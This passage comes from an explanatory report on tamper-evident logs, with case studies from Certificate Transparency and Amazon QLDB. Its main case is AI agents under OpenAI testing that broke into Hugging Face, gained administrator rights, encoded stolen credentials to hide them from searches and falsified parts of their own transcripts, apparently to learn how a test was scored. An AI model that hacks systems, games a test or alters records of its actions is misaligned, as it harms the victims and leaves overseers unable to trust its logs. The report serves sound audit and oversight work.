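| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI, and possibly the agents | Most transcripts lack some activity |
| Messages between the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI, and agents with administrator rights | Agents also communicated elsewhere |

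Hugging Face described the first two sets in a technical timeline, which is partly reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the sandbox that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with the company's own logs and recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

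Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its analysts examined "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. They may have examined everything they had, but the later account makes clear that the log did not include everything the agents had done. Without an independent count of the actions, nobody can say what fraction is missing. Anchoring the recovered file now could not reveal entries that the agents removed before Hugging Face retrieved it.

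Even the entries that survived were hard to use. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, because the agents had encoded them. Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out the encoding. An auditor may therefore miss encoded information even in a complete, unaltered log.

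Hashes did help show whether Hugging Face's published software was still safe, which customers needed to know because the agents had gained permission to change the company's source code. According to noze, the published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) matched their expected hashes, and a review found no unauthorised changes to the code. The comparison works like an external anchor if the agents could not alter the list of expected hashes. It cannot show what the agents read or copied, since reading a file does not change its hash.

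### Why the investigators asked for more transcripts

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and could only ask for material.

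OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method favours agents whose part in the attack was already recognisable. After the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1196 transcripts, found by a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1300 transcripts.

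To test the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were missing some activity, some of it after the system had reset an agent's environment, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. A second writer makes this kind of comparison possible, but OpenAI supplied both records here, so the comparison is better at finding accidental gaps than at ruling out deliberate ones. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction.

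If OpenAI had sent an outsider the number of transcripts and a head hash every hour during the tests, the investigators could have asked for all the transcripts and checked that none was missing. They could then have run their own search instead of relying on OpenAI's selection. Searching everything would have taken much longer than six days, because OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents.

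The messages in question date from 8 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights on the servers that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to, but could not rule it out. An hourly anchor would have settled the question for nearly all the messages.

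The agents also looked into ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

Records held by different parties could still corroborate each other. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access at the same time. The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which had the agents' commands, believed their goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who also had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that their main goal was to learn how the test was scored. A perfect log of actions would not have settled this, because the same break-in fits both motives.

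### A log broken by one bit

Tamper-evident logs can also fail without an attacker. Failures in Certificate Transparency are unusually public because outsiders routinely download its logs and recompute their tree roots. In 2021 one outsider found that Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, no longer matched its signed root. A single bit in the hash of one certificate had flipped, most likely because of a hardware fault.

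The toy chain from the invoice example shows why such a small error is permanent. Suppose the computer calculates a hash of 657 for row 2, but a fault changes it to 656 before the program uses it for row 3. Row 3 then gives 7 × 656 + 905 = 5497, so its hash is 497. Row 4 gives 7 × 497 + 907 = 4386, so its hash is 386, which the company sends to an outsider. Every row is accurate and nobody has altered the table, but anyone who recomputes the chain gets 435.

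The company cannot correct row 2 without contradicting its anchor. The corrected chain would end in 435, and an outsider could not distinguish the correction from tampering. If the company leaves the error, verification fails every time. DigiCert faced the same choice with a log whose hashes anyone could check, and it had no feasible way to find a certificate that matched the faulty hash. It stopped using the log and opened a replacement.

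An auditor can often tell such a fault from tampering, provided the log keeps its intermediate hashes. She recomputes the hash of the suspicious entry and compares it with the stored one. If somebody substituted another entry, the two SHA-256 hashes should differ in about half of their 256 bits. The chance that they would differ in exactly one is

$$\frac{256}{2^{256}} = 2^{-248}$$

so a difference of one bit points to a fault in the stored hash. If only the final value survives, this test is impossible.

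A single flipped bit in the data can turn a payment of 9500 euros into 1500, because the characters 9 and 1 differ by one bit in the common text encoding ASCII. A hardware fault or an administrator could cause this. The auditor can recover the original by trying a flip of each of the 4000 bits in a 500-byte row, but this doesn't show whether a fault or a person changed it.

In 2016, Google's Aviator log did not add some certificates within the promised 24 hours, and Google's browser team stopped accepting it for new certificates. In 2020, intruders exploited a flaw in the software that managed DigiCert's servers and may have gained access to the signing key of its CT2 log, so DigiCert took the log out of service. In an agent's log, a delay like Aviator's would mean that an anchor arrives late. If intruders may have the signing key, a signature no longer proves who produced a head hash, unless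 somebody else holds a copy of the hash from before the break-in.

Browsers generally require promises from at least two logs, so certificates usually survive the loss of one. The same redundancy is a reason to send each head hash to more than one service. Companies that anchor agent logs need to decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch, since either fraud or a hardware failure can cause one. A company that always assumes fraud will accuse honest employees, but a dishonest administrator can use hardware failure as an excuse if the company always accepts that explanation.

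### The end of Amazon's ledger database

A log can also last longer than the service that proves it is intact. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept every change in an append-only journal protected by hashes. A customer could save a digest of the journal and later request a proof from QLDB that a particular document was in the journal. In July 2024 Amazon announced that it would close the service on 31 July 2025.

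After QLDB closed, a customer who had saved only digests could not get new proofs. To use an old digest, a verifier also needs an export of the journal, the exact rules QLDB used to convert each record to bytes and hash it, and software that implements them.

Moving records from QLDB to another database does not by itself preserve the old proofs. If QLDB stored an amount as 9500 and the new database writes 9500.00, the amount is the same but its hash is different. Amazon suggested moving to a version of PostgreSQL, whose ordinary tables an administrator can edit.

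The safest way to move an anchored log is to keep an untouched export of the old log and link the new one to it. The first entry of the new log can contain the old digest, the number of old entries and a hash of the exported file. The company then anchors that entry while the old service is still running and an outsider can compare the export with the original log. An insider has the best opportunity to leave something out during the transfer, so Mitra and colleagues' point about moving records between write-once servers also applies here.

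Anchors have the same weakness if only their provider can check them. A signed timestamp remains useful after the timestamp authority closes, as long as the customer kept the signature, the certificate for the signing key and evidence that the key was valid at the time. If the customer kept only a link to the authority's website, the proof is lost when the website shuts down. An AI company that may need to explain an agent's actions ten years later should therefore test now whether it can verify its anchors on a computer with no connection to the original service.

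### The rewrites that nobody finds

These cases do not show how often people alter logs, because each of them attracted attention: Sharp demanded a ransom, hundreds of subpostmasters fought the Post Office in court, and PocketOS's customers noticed immediately that their reservations were gone. If an administrator changed one old amount and kept quiet, nobody would have a reason to look for the change.

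A count of known cases does not show how many rewrites went undetected. Ten known cases imply about twenty in total if investigators find half of all rewrites, but about a thousand if they find one in a hundred. A successful rewrite of an unanchored log leaves no evidence from which to estimate the detection rate.

Checking anchored logs at random would give a better estimate, because suspicion would not determine which logs were checked. The estimate would still cover only changes made after an anchor at companies that use anchors. Those companies may well have fewer dishonest administrators than others, or administrators who know when the next anchor is due.
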